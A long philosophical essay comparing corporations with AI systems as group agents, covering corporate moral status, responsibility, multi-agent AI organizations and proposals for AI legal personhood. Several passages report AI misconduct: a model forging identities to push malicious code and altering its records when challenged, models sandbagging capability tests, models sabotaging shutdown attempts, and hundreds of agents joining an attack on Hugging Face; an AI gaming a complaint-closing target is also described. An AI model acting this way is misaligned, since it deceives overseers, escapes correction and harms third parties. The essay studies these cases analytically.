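The ten friends who own the bakery company want to retire. The company can pay all its debts, so English law lets them close it if the directors formally declare this and at least three quarters of the shareholders' votes are in favour. Suppose every employee has found an equally good job, every supplier has received full payment, and another baker will sell the same bread at the same price. No human will be worse off, so if closing the company would still wrong someone, it must be the company itself.

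List would say that it wrongs no one. He suggests that only a being capable of experience can matter morally for its own sake. A company can still have rights, but only as a way of protecting people. The bakery's right to its ovens, for instance, protects the friends who invested in it and the suppliers who gave it credit. If nobody needs that protection any more, the right has no justification. List uses the same principle to criticize corporations' unlimited right to spend money on political speech. Companies have no claim to this right if it doesn't serve individuals' interests.

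This conclusion fills a gap in List and Pettit's earlier book, which said that companies should be held responsible like people but should not have the same rights. Critics asked why not, if companies and people are agents in the same sense. List answers that being an agent is enough to have duties, but having rights for one's own sake also requires conscious experience.

Having goals does not seem to be enough to give a company interests. One could object that an agent has an interest in whatever it wants, whether or not it feels anything, so if the bakery company is an agent that wants to stay in business, closing it goes against its interests. But by the same reasoning, List and Pettit's robot would have an interest in upright cylinders, and switching it off while one was lying on its side would be a small wrong. The friends could also vote to make closure the company's goal, and then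 closing it would be good for it. If someone talked a healthy woman into wanting to die, we would still think that death was bad for her because of the life she would miss, but a company without experiences has no such life to miss.

In *Group Agents and Moral Status* (2021), Adam Lovett and Stefan Riedener agree that organizations have no right to vote and no strong right to life, but they think we can owe organizations gratitude and can owe it to them to keep promises. Suppose a lifeboat charity rescued a sailor thirty years ago, and he now gives it money every Christmas because he thinks he owes it something. An individualist can explain most of this debt by pointing to the crew, the donors, and the sailors the charity might still rescue. If the crew and donors have died and no more ships pass that way, he may still feel grateful to the charity, but it would be odd for him to insist that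 it stay open for its own sake. So even if he owes the charity something, it doesn't follow that the bakery company has a right to survive.

Schwitzgebel worries about the moral implications if large companies turn out to be conscious. But consciousness alone wouldn't show that closing the bakery company was bad for it. We would also need to know whether its experiences were pleasant, or whether it cared about having more of them, and nobody knows how to find out. List estimates that any such experiences would be slighter than a mouse's, and they would stop every evening on Kramer's account. The friends would need only a modest reason to close the company, and wanting to retire is probably enough. Most closures do hurt staff, who lose their jobs, and customers, who lose a shop they liked, and these people have a complaint whether or not the company does.

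## What the comparison between corporations and AI systems shows, and where it fails

A bakery company can own ovens and perhaps pursue goals, but it probably feels nothing. Many people would describe an AI system in much the same way. Some writers conclude that companies were the first artificial intelligences, which would mean that people already have several centuries of experience with AI.

### Companies as slow machines

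The science fiction writer Stross (2017) gave the best-known version of the comparison in a talk at a hackers' conference. He called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and said AI was invented some time between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain created a public register of companies.

Stross compares companies to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would use up all the metal in the solar system to do it. Companies make different things, but they all need revenue to survive. Revenue is an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues as a means to its other goals. Stross infers that companies will pursue it even when this harms people, and will try to change any rules that get in their way.

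Regulators are supposed to prevent this, but Stross thinks they are too slow. For example, the European Union's rule that websites must warn visitors about tracking cookies arrived in 2011, but it would have been useful in the mid-1990s. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, said in 1995 that it went through five years' worth of change every year. By that measure, Stross says, the rule came nearly a century late. He expects the law to do even worse against real AI systems.

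Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) attributes a similar view to the writer Ted Chiang, and adds that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are really afraid of their own companies. This may be true of some of them, but a fear can have an odd motive and still be justified.

One weakness in Stross's argument about revenue is that companies that earn no money go bust, so the survivors will all earn money whether or not they tried to maximize it. He also admits that real companies have several aims, including those of the people in charge. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, which can't change its goal, a bank's board can lower its ceiling on defaults at the next meeting.

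In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) uses a textbook definition from AI research, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, such as a robot's motors. A company keeps some of its knowledge in databases and most of it in its employees' heads, and it reasons partly through its business processes. Kuipers grants that a tiny company is indistinguishable from its founder, but thinks a large one is a separate agent. His evidence is that Apple got rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

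Jobs's ouster from Apple shows that the company was not the same thing as Jobs. It doesn't show that Apple was an agent over and above its people, because the members of a tennis club can also vote to expel its founder. Kuipers accepts that one could describe the ouster as office politics, but thinks that office politics is also how a company makes decisions.

Kuipers concludes that the danger of robots taking over is very small, and that people should worry more about corporations, the rich and potentially immortal agents they already live with. Corporations have no conscience, because they can't feel guilt or shame. But he doesn't think the law forces them to be ruthless. American courts let directors consider workers, customers and the environment, as long as they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests.

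In *The Handover*, the political theorist Runciman (2023) includes states as well as companies in the comparison with AI. He starts from Hobbes, who thought of the state as an automaton, something "made not born", as Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0* explains. Publishers Weekly's *The Handover* summarizes his view that states and companies are artificial persons, which can pursue projects for longer than a human life and handle more information than any individual. According to Smith, in *Cyborgs Old & New*, Runciman infers that these older artificial intelligences are both a model for understanding AI and the best means of restraining it. Smith adds that states and companies are now using AI in ways that undermine people's freedom, so people will have to repair these institutions before relying on them.

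Runciman says corporations and states are "both like and unlike AIs" (quoted in the Kirkus review of *The Handover*). The Irish politician Donohoe (2023) objects in a review that states and corporations don't exist independently of their voters and shareholders. That is true, but a group can depend on its members and still be an agent, as List and Pettit argue.

List makes the boldest claim, that group agents are a special case of AI systems, with social instead of electronic hardware. If functionalism is right, neurons, computer chips, and people following procedures could all support beliefs and goals, and some agents may combine them. He infers that philosophers' and lawyers' work on companies can serve as a template for deciding how to treat AI.

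A functionalist who believes in group agents can easily classify both corporations and AI systems as agents, but this classification doesn't support many predictions. A mouse and a bank are both agents by List's definition, yet studying mice tells us little about banks. A lesson about companies applies to AI only if AI systems share the features of companies that the lesson depends on.

### Members and makers

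A company is made up of people, whereas an AI system is only brought into existence by them. List uses this distinction to answer a criticism. A group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes, which makes it tempting to reduce the one to the other, and he and Pettit needed their impossibility theorem to block that reduction. List concedes that he has no such theorem for AI, but he thinks he doesn't need one. An AI system's states don't supervene on anybody's attitudes, so there is no similar temptation to reduce them to what its designers think.

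Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, use a mortgage example to illustrate a difference between corporations and AI systems. A racist programmer writes a program that approves loans in a racist pattern. He later gives up his racist beliefs, but the program keeps approving loans in the same pattern. Bhargava and Velasquez say that if all the members of a racist group gave up their racist beliefs, the group would change too, because its members would start to remove its racist policies.

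The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because a lending rule can survive even if nobody at the bank believes in it, as the baker's case shows. But someone has to keep applying it. If all the bank's officers ignored the manual, the rule would stop affecting borrowers at once, whereas the mortgage program would keep running until somebody switched it off.

List is therefore right that an AI system is distinct from its makers, but this is easy to establish, because a thermostat is distinct from its makers too. The hard part is showing that the system is an agent at all, whereas for a company it is showing that there is any agent besides the members.

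### Staff who can refuse

A bank can cheat its customers only if its employees do the cheating. An accountant may refuse to sign the accounts, a clerk may take documents to a newspaper, and a whole department may resign. Stross compares employees to the replaceable cells of a body, but employees, unlike cells, can read their instructions and object to them.

Employees can refuse to take part in wrongdoing or report it, but this often fails to prevent it, as happened at Wells Fargo. Still, it is hard to find enough people to carry out a plan that would disgust almost everyone, and harder to keep them all from talking about it.

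The chips and lines of code in an AI system can't object. Developers can train the system as a whole to refuse harmful requests, but if the training has a flaw, the system may have no other part that can catch it. But the parts of an AI system can't be victims, either. Velasquez has long worried that people who treat a company as a person will sacrifice its employees to its interests. He and Bhargava point out that this worry doesn't apply to computer chips.

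### Speed and understanding

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, examined the comparison in *Why Not Just: Think of AGI Like a Corporation?* (2018). Companies can do many things at once and combine the skills of many specialists, so in some respects they are more capable than any person. But their ideas come from people, and someone has to recognize a good idea before the company can use it. An AI system need not have these limits.

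Adding people helps less than one might expect. Suppose a firm asks its staff how to solve a problem, and the quality of their ideas follows a bell curve. On average, the best of ten ideas will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. These figures assume that managers always spot the best idea. If their ratings have only a 0.5 correlation with true quality, the idea they choose from 1,000 will be about 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical one, barely better than the best of ten.

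In 1999, more than 50,000 people played together over the internet in a chess match against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. They had a day to vote on each move and four strong young players to advise them. The group played far better than most of its members could have alone, but it lost.

Miles's argument applies better to single insights than to work that people can divide. An aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner that no employee fully understands, because each engineer has to understand only one part and test flights reveal many of the mistakes. Companies can also act faster than people by using software, as the high-frequency traders did in the Flash Crash. But people had to write those programs and decide to run them, and a bank may have to wait for its next board meeting to change its lending policy.

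Recent security incidents are better evidence of what AI systems can do than of how fast they do it. Fourie cites several incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in July 2026, in which AI systems took unauthorized and sometimes illegal actions during tests.

He gives more detail about an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August. During a security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several false identities, and then tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the model altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

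Humans could understand everything Mythos 5 did. A gang of fraudsters could have used the same tricks, and the institute could explain afterwards what the model had done. Fourie calls the evidence anecdotal, and a few incidents can't show how often such things happen. But they do make one of Stross's judgments look dated. In 2017 he saw little sign that self-directed AI systems were coming "any time now".

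### Copies, assets and officers

Kuipers says that companies are easier to create than people and can split and merge in ways people can't. This is true of their legal form. Registering a shell company takes little time, but opening a second branch of a working bank means hiring and training people, who may develop habits of their own. Anyone with the files and enough computers, however, can copy an AI system exactly.

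Exact copies of a program have the same faults. If one loan officer misreads a form, the officer at the next desk may catch the mistake, but a thousand copies of a program will all make it. Copies also make it harder to assign blame. Kuipers observes that society can give people rights and responsibilities because the number of people and their identities are fairly stable. If one copy of a program causes an accident, it would make sense to withdraw all of them, since the others would have done the same, but we would not imprison a criminal's identical twin for that reason.

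A court can hold a company to account by taking its assets or punishing its officers, and American courts took money from Volkswagen and punished two of its employees. An AI system normally has no assets or officers. Bhargava and Velasquez suggest that infecting a self-driving car with a virus to punish it for killing someone would achieve about as much as shooting arrows at the sky to punish it for a tornado. For now, a victim has to sue the people or companies behind the system.

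A developer can, however, stop an AI system, retrain it, or put it in the same situation a thousand times with small changes, and no regulator can do these things to a bank. Bank regulators can't rerun 2007 with a different chief executive. These tests aren't fully reliable. Fourie notes that some AI systems deliberately perform badly when researchers test their abilities. Volkswagen did something similar with its defeat devices.

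### Does corporate responsibility tell us anything about AI?

Several legal scholars have argued that if a company can be responsible, an AI system can be too. Bhargava and Velasquez think this is a mistake, whatever the truth about AI. (Velasquez is the same philosopher who objected to French.)

They first consider the moral reasons for and against holding companies responsible. Supporters say, for example, that punishing a company encourages its shareholders to supervise the managers, while opponents say it hurts innocent employees. Both reasons depend on the company being made up of people. Punishing an AI system has no such effect on its parts, so neither applies to it.

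Their second argument is a dilemma about harm that a company seems to have done:

1. If the members who brought about the harm are responsible for it, the company has an excuse. It could do only what they made it do, like someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist controls.
2. If none of those members is responsible, it still doesn't follow that the company is.

Conclusion: In neither case can we conclude that the company is to blame.

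They support the second part with a story about a Mafia boss who wants to kill a rival. Before he can act, the toddler in his arms fires a gun, thinking it's a toy, and kills the rival. The boss wanted the death and the toddler is blameless, but the boss isn't a murderer, because his wish didn't cause the death in the right way. Likewise, a company's bad intentions don't make it responsible for everything its blameless employees do.

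The first part of the dilemma is unconvincing. It depends on seeing the members as outsiders who take control of the company, but on List and Pettit's account, a company acts through members who follow its procedures. If a company could be excused because its members made it act, a person could also blame her neurons for what she does. Bhargava and Velasquez could answer that neurons have no intentions. But in the printer's loan case, none of the three department heads intended the bank to lend, so it's hard to see them as imposing their will on it.

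The second part's requirement is fair, but some companies can meet it. If a bank asks for smaller deposits because its board raised the ceiling on defaults, we can clearly trace the act to the goal. Bhargava and Velasquez also complain that theories of corporate responsibility leave no room for excuses. They imagine that a foreign government's secret agent inside the oil company BP caused a spill that had nothing to do with BP's policies. Pettit's conditions seem to allow for an excuse here, because BP had no control over the agent and no evidence of what he was planning.

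Their conclusion about AI is more persuasive. An AI system doesn't act through human members, so one can argue that it is responsible without first settling whether companies are. (Some AI systems consist of several AI agents, which makes them more like organizations.) One could ask whether the system meets Pettit's three conditions, which he stated for any agent. The corporate case helps to answer the objection that only human beings could be responsible, but it can't show that any particular AI system is.

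But they go too far when they say that humans don't operate AI agents "in any meaningful sense". Someone usually gives the system its task and its access to other computers. In List's adaptation of his three roles to AI, a person may share responsibility for what a system does by knowingly operating it, by authorizing its use as an owner or regulator, or by designing it. A manager who could blame the software for a decision would face much the same temptation as one who can blame the company.

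### Large models as institutions

Farrell and colleagues argue in *Science* that the large models behind chatbots resemble markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to think of any of these as intelligent agents. A large model summarizes an enormous amount of human writing, much as a price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application indirectly gets help from thousands of earlier applicants, and from the workers who rated the model's answers during its training.

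People and other animals explore a changing world, revise their picture of it and form new goals. Farrell and colleagues say that a language model, by contrast, only generates likely text and has no conception of truth, which is why it so often makes things up. They want people to ask who will profit from large models and whether the models will make culture more uniform, instead of worrying about superintelligent machines. They also point out that societies had to build new institutions, such as deposit insurance for banking and libel laws for print, to control earlier technologies.

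Those are good questions whether or not AI systems are agents. But markets are a better example of non-agents than bureaucracies are. A market has no office that compares its results with a goal, whereas a tax office that changes its audits when it finds a new kind of evasion meets List's conditions. A social technology can therefore also be an agent.

Their description also suits a model that drafts a letter and then stops, but it fits less well when developers connect a model to a program that lets it use tools, see the results and keep trying until it reaches a goal. The whole system may then meet List's conditions even if the model inside it only predicts text, just as a bank may have a lending policy that none of its clerks knows about. Mythos 5's attempts to get its code approved look more like the behaviour of such a system than like a library catalogue, to which Farrell and colleagues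 compare language models, among other things. They accept that an artificial system could become an agent. In March 2025 they thought existing systems were still very far from human abilities, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that the gap has shrunk.

### Legal agents, moral agents and plain agents

Fourie's typology, published in August 2026, helps to show where these writers really disagree. It sorts agency by whether it is moral or legal, whether it belongs to an individual or a collective, and whether the agent is human. Each of the eight combinations is conventional, contested or controversial:

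| Type of agency | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, individual, human | An adult who makes a moral choice | Conventional |
| Legal, individual, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Legal, collective, non-human | A corporation that signs a contract | Conventional |
| Moral, collective, human | A nation that shares guilt for a war | Contested |
| Legal, collective, human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
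| Moral, collective, non-human | A corporation that deserves blame | Contested |
| Legal, individual, non-human | An AI system that incurs its own debts | Controversial |
| Moral, individual, non-human | An AI system that deserves blame | Controversial |

Fourie separates legal agency from legal personality. A legal agent can create or change rights and duties by its own acts. A newborn baby is a legal person but can't do this. He suggests considering legal agency for very capable AI systems when nobody can fairly trace what they did to a human decision. He wants this to supplement the responsibility of developers and owners, not replace it.

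The typology shows that Bhargava and Velasquez disagree with List mainly about moral agency. They reject the argument that if corporations can be blamed, AI systems can be too, but they accept that the law's treatment of companies could be a precedent for making robots legal persons, a step the European Union had been considering.

Fourie's table has no place for something that has beliefs and goals without being a moral or legal agent, such as a fox or the robot that sets cylinders upright. Farrell and colleagues doubt that large models are agents even in this basic sense, while Kuipers claims that companies are. So the typology can't settle whether companies or AI systems are intentional agents. Calling a claim "controversial" also describes only whether people currently accept it, and the claim may still be true.

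### Which lessons carry over

The lesson about bad targets carries over best, because it doesn't depend on what the system is made of. Wells Fargo measured how good its customer relationships were by counting accounts, and its staff opened accounts that customers didn't want. An AI system trained to close as many complaints as possible may close them without solving anyone's problem. In both cases, it helps to have someone who gains nothing from the numbers check them against what customers say. The check has to come sooner for an AI system, because it could close a million complaints before the next quarterly review.

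Responsibility for an AI system's conduct may be spread across its developer, the firm that uses it and whoever gave it the task, just as responsibility for HBOS's lending was spread across leaders, directors and managers. Fourie says that nobody has attributed the unauthorized actions that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 to any particular agent, whether a company or a developer. It would be sensible to decide who is responsible for a system before it goes into use, when nobody yet has a reason to avoid responsibility.

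The history of companies is much weaker evidence that people will be able to control AI. People have lived with powerful companies for centuries, but those companies needed employees who could refuse orders, planned at human speed, and had property that courts could seize. These constraints are part of why society coped with companies, so it can't assume it will cope with AI systems that lack them. The failure to control some companies also doesn't show that AI is uncontrollable, because people can pause an AI system and test it a thousand times, which they can't do with a bank.

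Corporate rights don't carry over to AI systems either, at least on List's view that these rights exist to protect people. An AI system has no members to protect, and the firm that owns it can already hold property in its own name. List thinks a conscious AI system might deserve rights for its own sake, but that argument would depend on the system's experiences, so companies, which probably have none, could not serve as a precedent.

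## Organizations made of AI agents, and company law as a legal form for them

A single AI model has no members, but developers also build AI organizations, in which several agents with different roles communicate and work toward a common goal. A researcher can fill every role with copies of one model, give the same job to one copy working alone, and compare the results. Nobody can run this experiment on a bank. If the organization behaves differently from the single copy, its members' characters can't explain the difference, because they all have the same character as that copy.

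### One model, alone and in a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, ran this experiment on 12 tasks. They mainly used Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, where most of them work.

Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy, each modelled on American enforcement actions. One drew on the case of Countrywide Financial, a mortgage lender that paid $335 million to settle claims that it had charged minority borrowers more. In this task, a bank wants to raise lending profits by 25 per cent and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who refinance their loans and pay late fees. In one run, a single agent refused to help target these people and suggested clearer fees and financial education instead. An organization of agents recommended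 seeking customers in areas where households earn less than $45,000, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators.

The organization's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine the consultants' discussion before writing. Because both setups involved role-playing, it is less likely that role-playing alone explains the difference.

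Seven AI models from different companies then scored each proposal from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. The ethics rubric came from the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude, so a low score meant that a proposal departed from the standard its model was trained on. Organizations scored higher on business value, but single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Part of that gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals earn very high ethics scores. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points.

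To check whether the AI graders were simply rewarding cautious language, the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human raters gave single agents 0.72 and organizations 0.38, while the AI graders gave 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was smaller with human raters but still large. These raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so the researchers could not measure how much raters agreed.

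The other two tasks went to a software team, and the researchers scored them by running the finished programs. One program had to pick the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular. In one run, 20 per cent of the single agent's picks were false, compared with 88 per cent of the team's. One member of the team had written a document promising to minimize misinformation, but another had written code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. This may have been a mistake rather than a decision to put views ahead of truth. Shen and colleagues accept that failures of ability can cause failures of alignment.

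The second program decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The teams found cheaper policies than single agents did, but they also missed more cases of sepsis.

### What happened with other models

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The table shows how much lower organizations scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

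| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News articles | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

The newer model almost closed the gap in two settings. Its organizations also lost most of their advantage on business value there, so they were not both more ethical and equally profitable. In the news task, Opus 4.5 chose fewer false stories whether it worked alone or in a team, and the gap stayed the same.

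Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps as large as those of Opus 4.1, but the two OpenAI models did not show the general pattern. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, which made its organizations less effective than single agents. When the researchers graded the OpenAI models by OpenAI's published rules, differences appeared in only some scenarios, including the bank's. All five models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. Shen and colleagues claim only that a model that behaves well when working alone will not necessarily behave well in a team, and one model with a clear gap is enough to show that.

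### Why the teams did worse

After reading the agents' messages, Shen and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is the division of work. When a manager splits the job into parts, any ethical limit left out of the instructions tends to be lost. Consultants with broad roles raised concerns about the bank's request, while those who searched the web or projected revenue just did their part, much like the department heads who approved the printer's loan.

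The second cause is that objections had little effect. Some agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them. In the software team, one agent approved a plan that maximized misinformation, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

Both explanations are plausible, but they come from reading transcripts rather than from experiments that removed one cause at a time. The researchers varied the consultancy's design by sampling 90 organizations of 3 to 16 agents, with different chains of command and patterns of contact, but these differences had little effect on the gap. A better test of the first explanation would give some agents narrow instructions and others the whole request, with everything else the same.

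The experiment refutes the view that an organization is as ethical as its members. It doesn't refute individualism, because one can still explain each proposal by what every agent read and wrote. List and Spiekermann's test has a mixed result. The gap remained after large changes in the team's design, so an explanation should mention that the model was working in a team. But the gap nearly disappeared in two settings when Opus 4.5 replaced Opus 4.1, so the explanation has to mention the members too.

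### When the whole predicts more than its parts

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure whether a group of AI agents is more than a collection of separate agents. Ten agents each name a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many of them there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They need to respond differently from one another, because if they all make the same adjustment, they can keep overshooting the target. For example, if the total is 50 too low and all ten agents raise their numbers by 10, the total will be 50 too high, and if they all then lower their numbers by 10, it will be 50 too low again.

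One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

V is the group's error, and X₁ to X₁₀ are the individual guesses. I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each agent's guess gives separately. This can happen because parts can be informative only in combination. For example, if a light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it.

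Riedl found signs of such joint information even when the agents had only the rules of the game, but those agents coordinated poorly. Giving each agent a personality made their guesses differ in a stable way. These differences helped the group reach its goal only when he also told the agents to think about what the others might do.

A positive S does not make a group irreducible. The group's error is the sum of the guesses minus the target, so someone who knew the target and all ten guesses could predict the next error at least as well as someone who knew only the present error. A positive S rules out explanations that consider each agent separately, but few individualists would offer those. It doesn't establish agency either, since the poorly coordinated groups also showed joint information.

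### Rules that help weaker agents

Organization can also improve a group's conduct. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) gave AI agents a puzzle with 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards. No agent saw enough cards to solve it alone. Under Han's rules, each agent copied its clues into a standard form, a check rejected any entry that didn't match the card, and a final agent answered from the combined table.

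With these rules, an 8-billion-parameter model was right 58 percentage points more often than a 70-billion-parameter model that had the same cards and number of calls but no rules. The rules worked by bringing the clues together. The smaller model was right 26 per cent of the time when three agents saw only two cards each, and every time when four agents had four different cards each.

Han also found that rules lose their value when nobody can check the reports, or when a stronger model can combine the evidence on its own. The puzzles are artificial, but they help explain Shen and colleagues' results. Dividing the work did no harm in Han's puzzle because the rules brought all the clues together before anyone answered, whereas nothing in the consultancy ensured that an ethical objection reached the agent who wrote the proposal.

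### One attacker or seven hundred

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those 700 could be counted as one agent or as many.

The number of participants doesn't settle whether they form a group agent. Seven hundred copies of a program may do the same thing because they had the same training and the same task, much as ten funds may all sell the same bond. They would be a stronger candidate if they pooled what they learned, divided up the work, and carried on with the plan when some of them dropped out. The causal-abstraction test requires that a single imaginary attacker with one goal would respond to every relevant change as the group did. The 500 or so copies that stayed out don't count against there being a group agent, since a bank can defraud its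 customers without every employee taking part.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that courts will need answers to such questions. They distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects each AI action to a human who can be held responsible for it. Thick identity separates AI agents from one another by their goals, so that the law can penalize the right one.

Their example is a pair of identical twins. Whatever Betty does, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. By this reasoning, the attackers were one agent if each would have accepted being shut down so that the others could succeed.

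It isn't known how much AI models care about their copies in this way. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Those models resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This suggests that some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own, but the effect was small, and a change of wording can affect a model's answers for other reasons.

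### A company with no members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that company law already allows software to run a company that no human owns or controls. His method uses a limited liability company, whose owners are called members and whose internal rules come mostly from a contract called the operating agreement. A person sets up such a company as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns. The company then has no members, but it still owns its money and can make contracts, and the program determines what it does.

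The last step is the weakest, because a model statute that many American states have followed dissolves a company after 90 days without a member. Bayern's argument requires that the operating agreement can override this rule, and a court might not agree. The method also wouldn't work for an ordinary Delaware corporation, because its directors have to be human. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, thought algorithms could control companies but wanted the law to forbid it, because he expected such companies to be useful mainly for crime.

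If the method works, it separates legal personality from human control more completely than Salomon's company did. But the company would be an agent only if the program responded to information and goals.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AI agents run but humans own. It would be a legal person, and a public register would name its owners.

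A human company acts through people whom outsiders can identify, such as directors and managers. AI agents may copy themselves, merge or disappear within minutes, so the A-corp identifies itself with a secure digital key. Suppose a household's AI assistant holds the key and makes seventeen copies of itself to improve the internet connection. It can give one copy a token to inspect the settings and another a token to spend up to $100. A shop that receives an order checks that the token is genuine and covers the purchase. It doesn't need to know whether the buyer is the same AI it dealt with yesterday. Anything an AI does with a valid token counts as the A-corp's act.

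This solves the problem of thin identity, at least for acts that use a token, because each token can be traced to an A-corp and each A-corp to its owners. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop gradually. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and would hold both through A-corps. Those in charge of an A-corp would therefore give important powers only to agents that shared their goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their assets and fail, and the survivors would come to act like single agents with consistent goals. Such an A-corp would avoid harming people if the damages would exceed its gains.

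The prediction about survivors may be too optimistic. Human companies also fail if they waste their assets, but that didn't stop Wells Fargo's staff from opening false accounts for 14 years, against the bank's stated aims. The threat of damages also won't deter an agent whose only goal is to finish a task tonight if the damages aren't due until next year.

A more basic difficulty is that an AI can break into a network without showing a token. Arbel and colleagues think the law may eventually have to require A-corps for capable agents, and could enforce this through the firms that supply computing power. An unsigned attack would then still run on a computer that some A-corp had rented, but an attacker using its own machines or stolen ones would escape this enforcement.

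They would also give the owners limited liability, at least at first, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. Existing rules would still let courts make an owner pay in some cases. But an A-corp with $500 in its account can do $5 million of damage. Victims would be better protected if the law also required insurance or minimum capital.

### Whether humans could hide behind it

The main argument against legal personality for AI is that it would protect the people responsible from liability. Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Chesterman concludes that states could make AI systems legal persons but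 are not required to, and should not do so for now.

The contrast with companies is weaker than he suggests. The printer's loan can be traced to three heads of department, but none of them decided that the bank should lend. His worry about manufacturers is justified, though, because a company has already tried something similar. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues note in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800.

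The tribunal could hold the airline liable without deciding what the chatbot was. Chesterman points out that programs also make contracts for people without being legal persons. He compares an algorithm's error to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer. But unlike a pen, an AI agent chooses its words, and its owner may have no practical way to foresee what it will do.

Arbel and colleagues build their case on this difficulty. They ask what would happen if an employee of the retailer Walmart went on a killing spree and the law could punish only Walmart. Walmart often couldn't have known of the plan, while the employee could have prevented the crime by not committing it. They think the law will similarly need to influence AI agents directly. The comparison is limited because Walmart can't change its employees' characters the way a developer can retrain a model. But a developer who doesn't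 know which agent caused the harm, or why, may retrain the wrong one.

### What the law could create instead

Making a company for AI agents is not the same as making an AI a person, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes fictional persons, which the law creates, from natural persons, whom it recognizes because of what they are. According to the paper, when a river gets legal personality, the person is strictly an organization with rights and duties concerning the river. Similarly, the person in an A-corp would be the company, and the AI agents running it could remain objects in law. Alexander and colleagues say that the law treats AI systems as objects everywhere it has ruled on the question.

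Some American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho denied it in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognizing it. Such a ban wouldn't necessarily stop an A-corp, since the state would be registering a company. Delaware's rule that directors must be human might be a greater obstacle, although it isn't about AI personhood. Chesterman himself accepts that governments could create corporate structures for AI systems, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules for other companies.

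Alexander and colleagues think that treating every future AI system as an object will eventually make the law incoherent, for instance if people want to marry their companion robots or leave them money. An A-corp could receive the inheritance, but it would not make the marriage possible. If an AI system deserved rights for its own sake, it would have to be a natural person in their sense, and company law could not give it that status.

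Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would list AI agents as legal objects, without creating new legal persons, and tie each agent to at least one identified legal person. Software would check each act against the agent's legal authority before allowing it, and the responsible person could withdraw that authority. This would provide thin identity but not thick identity, because every penalty would fall on a human or an existing company. Whether that is enough depends on how well those humans and companies can control their agents.

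Courts may first have to judge the precautions that people took. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation in November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and a court could decide that claim without determining how many attackers there were.
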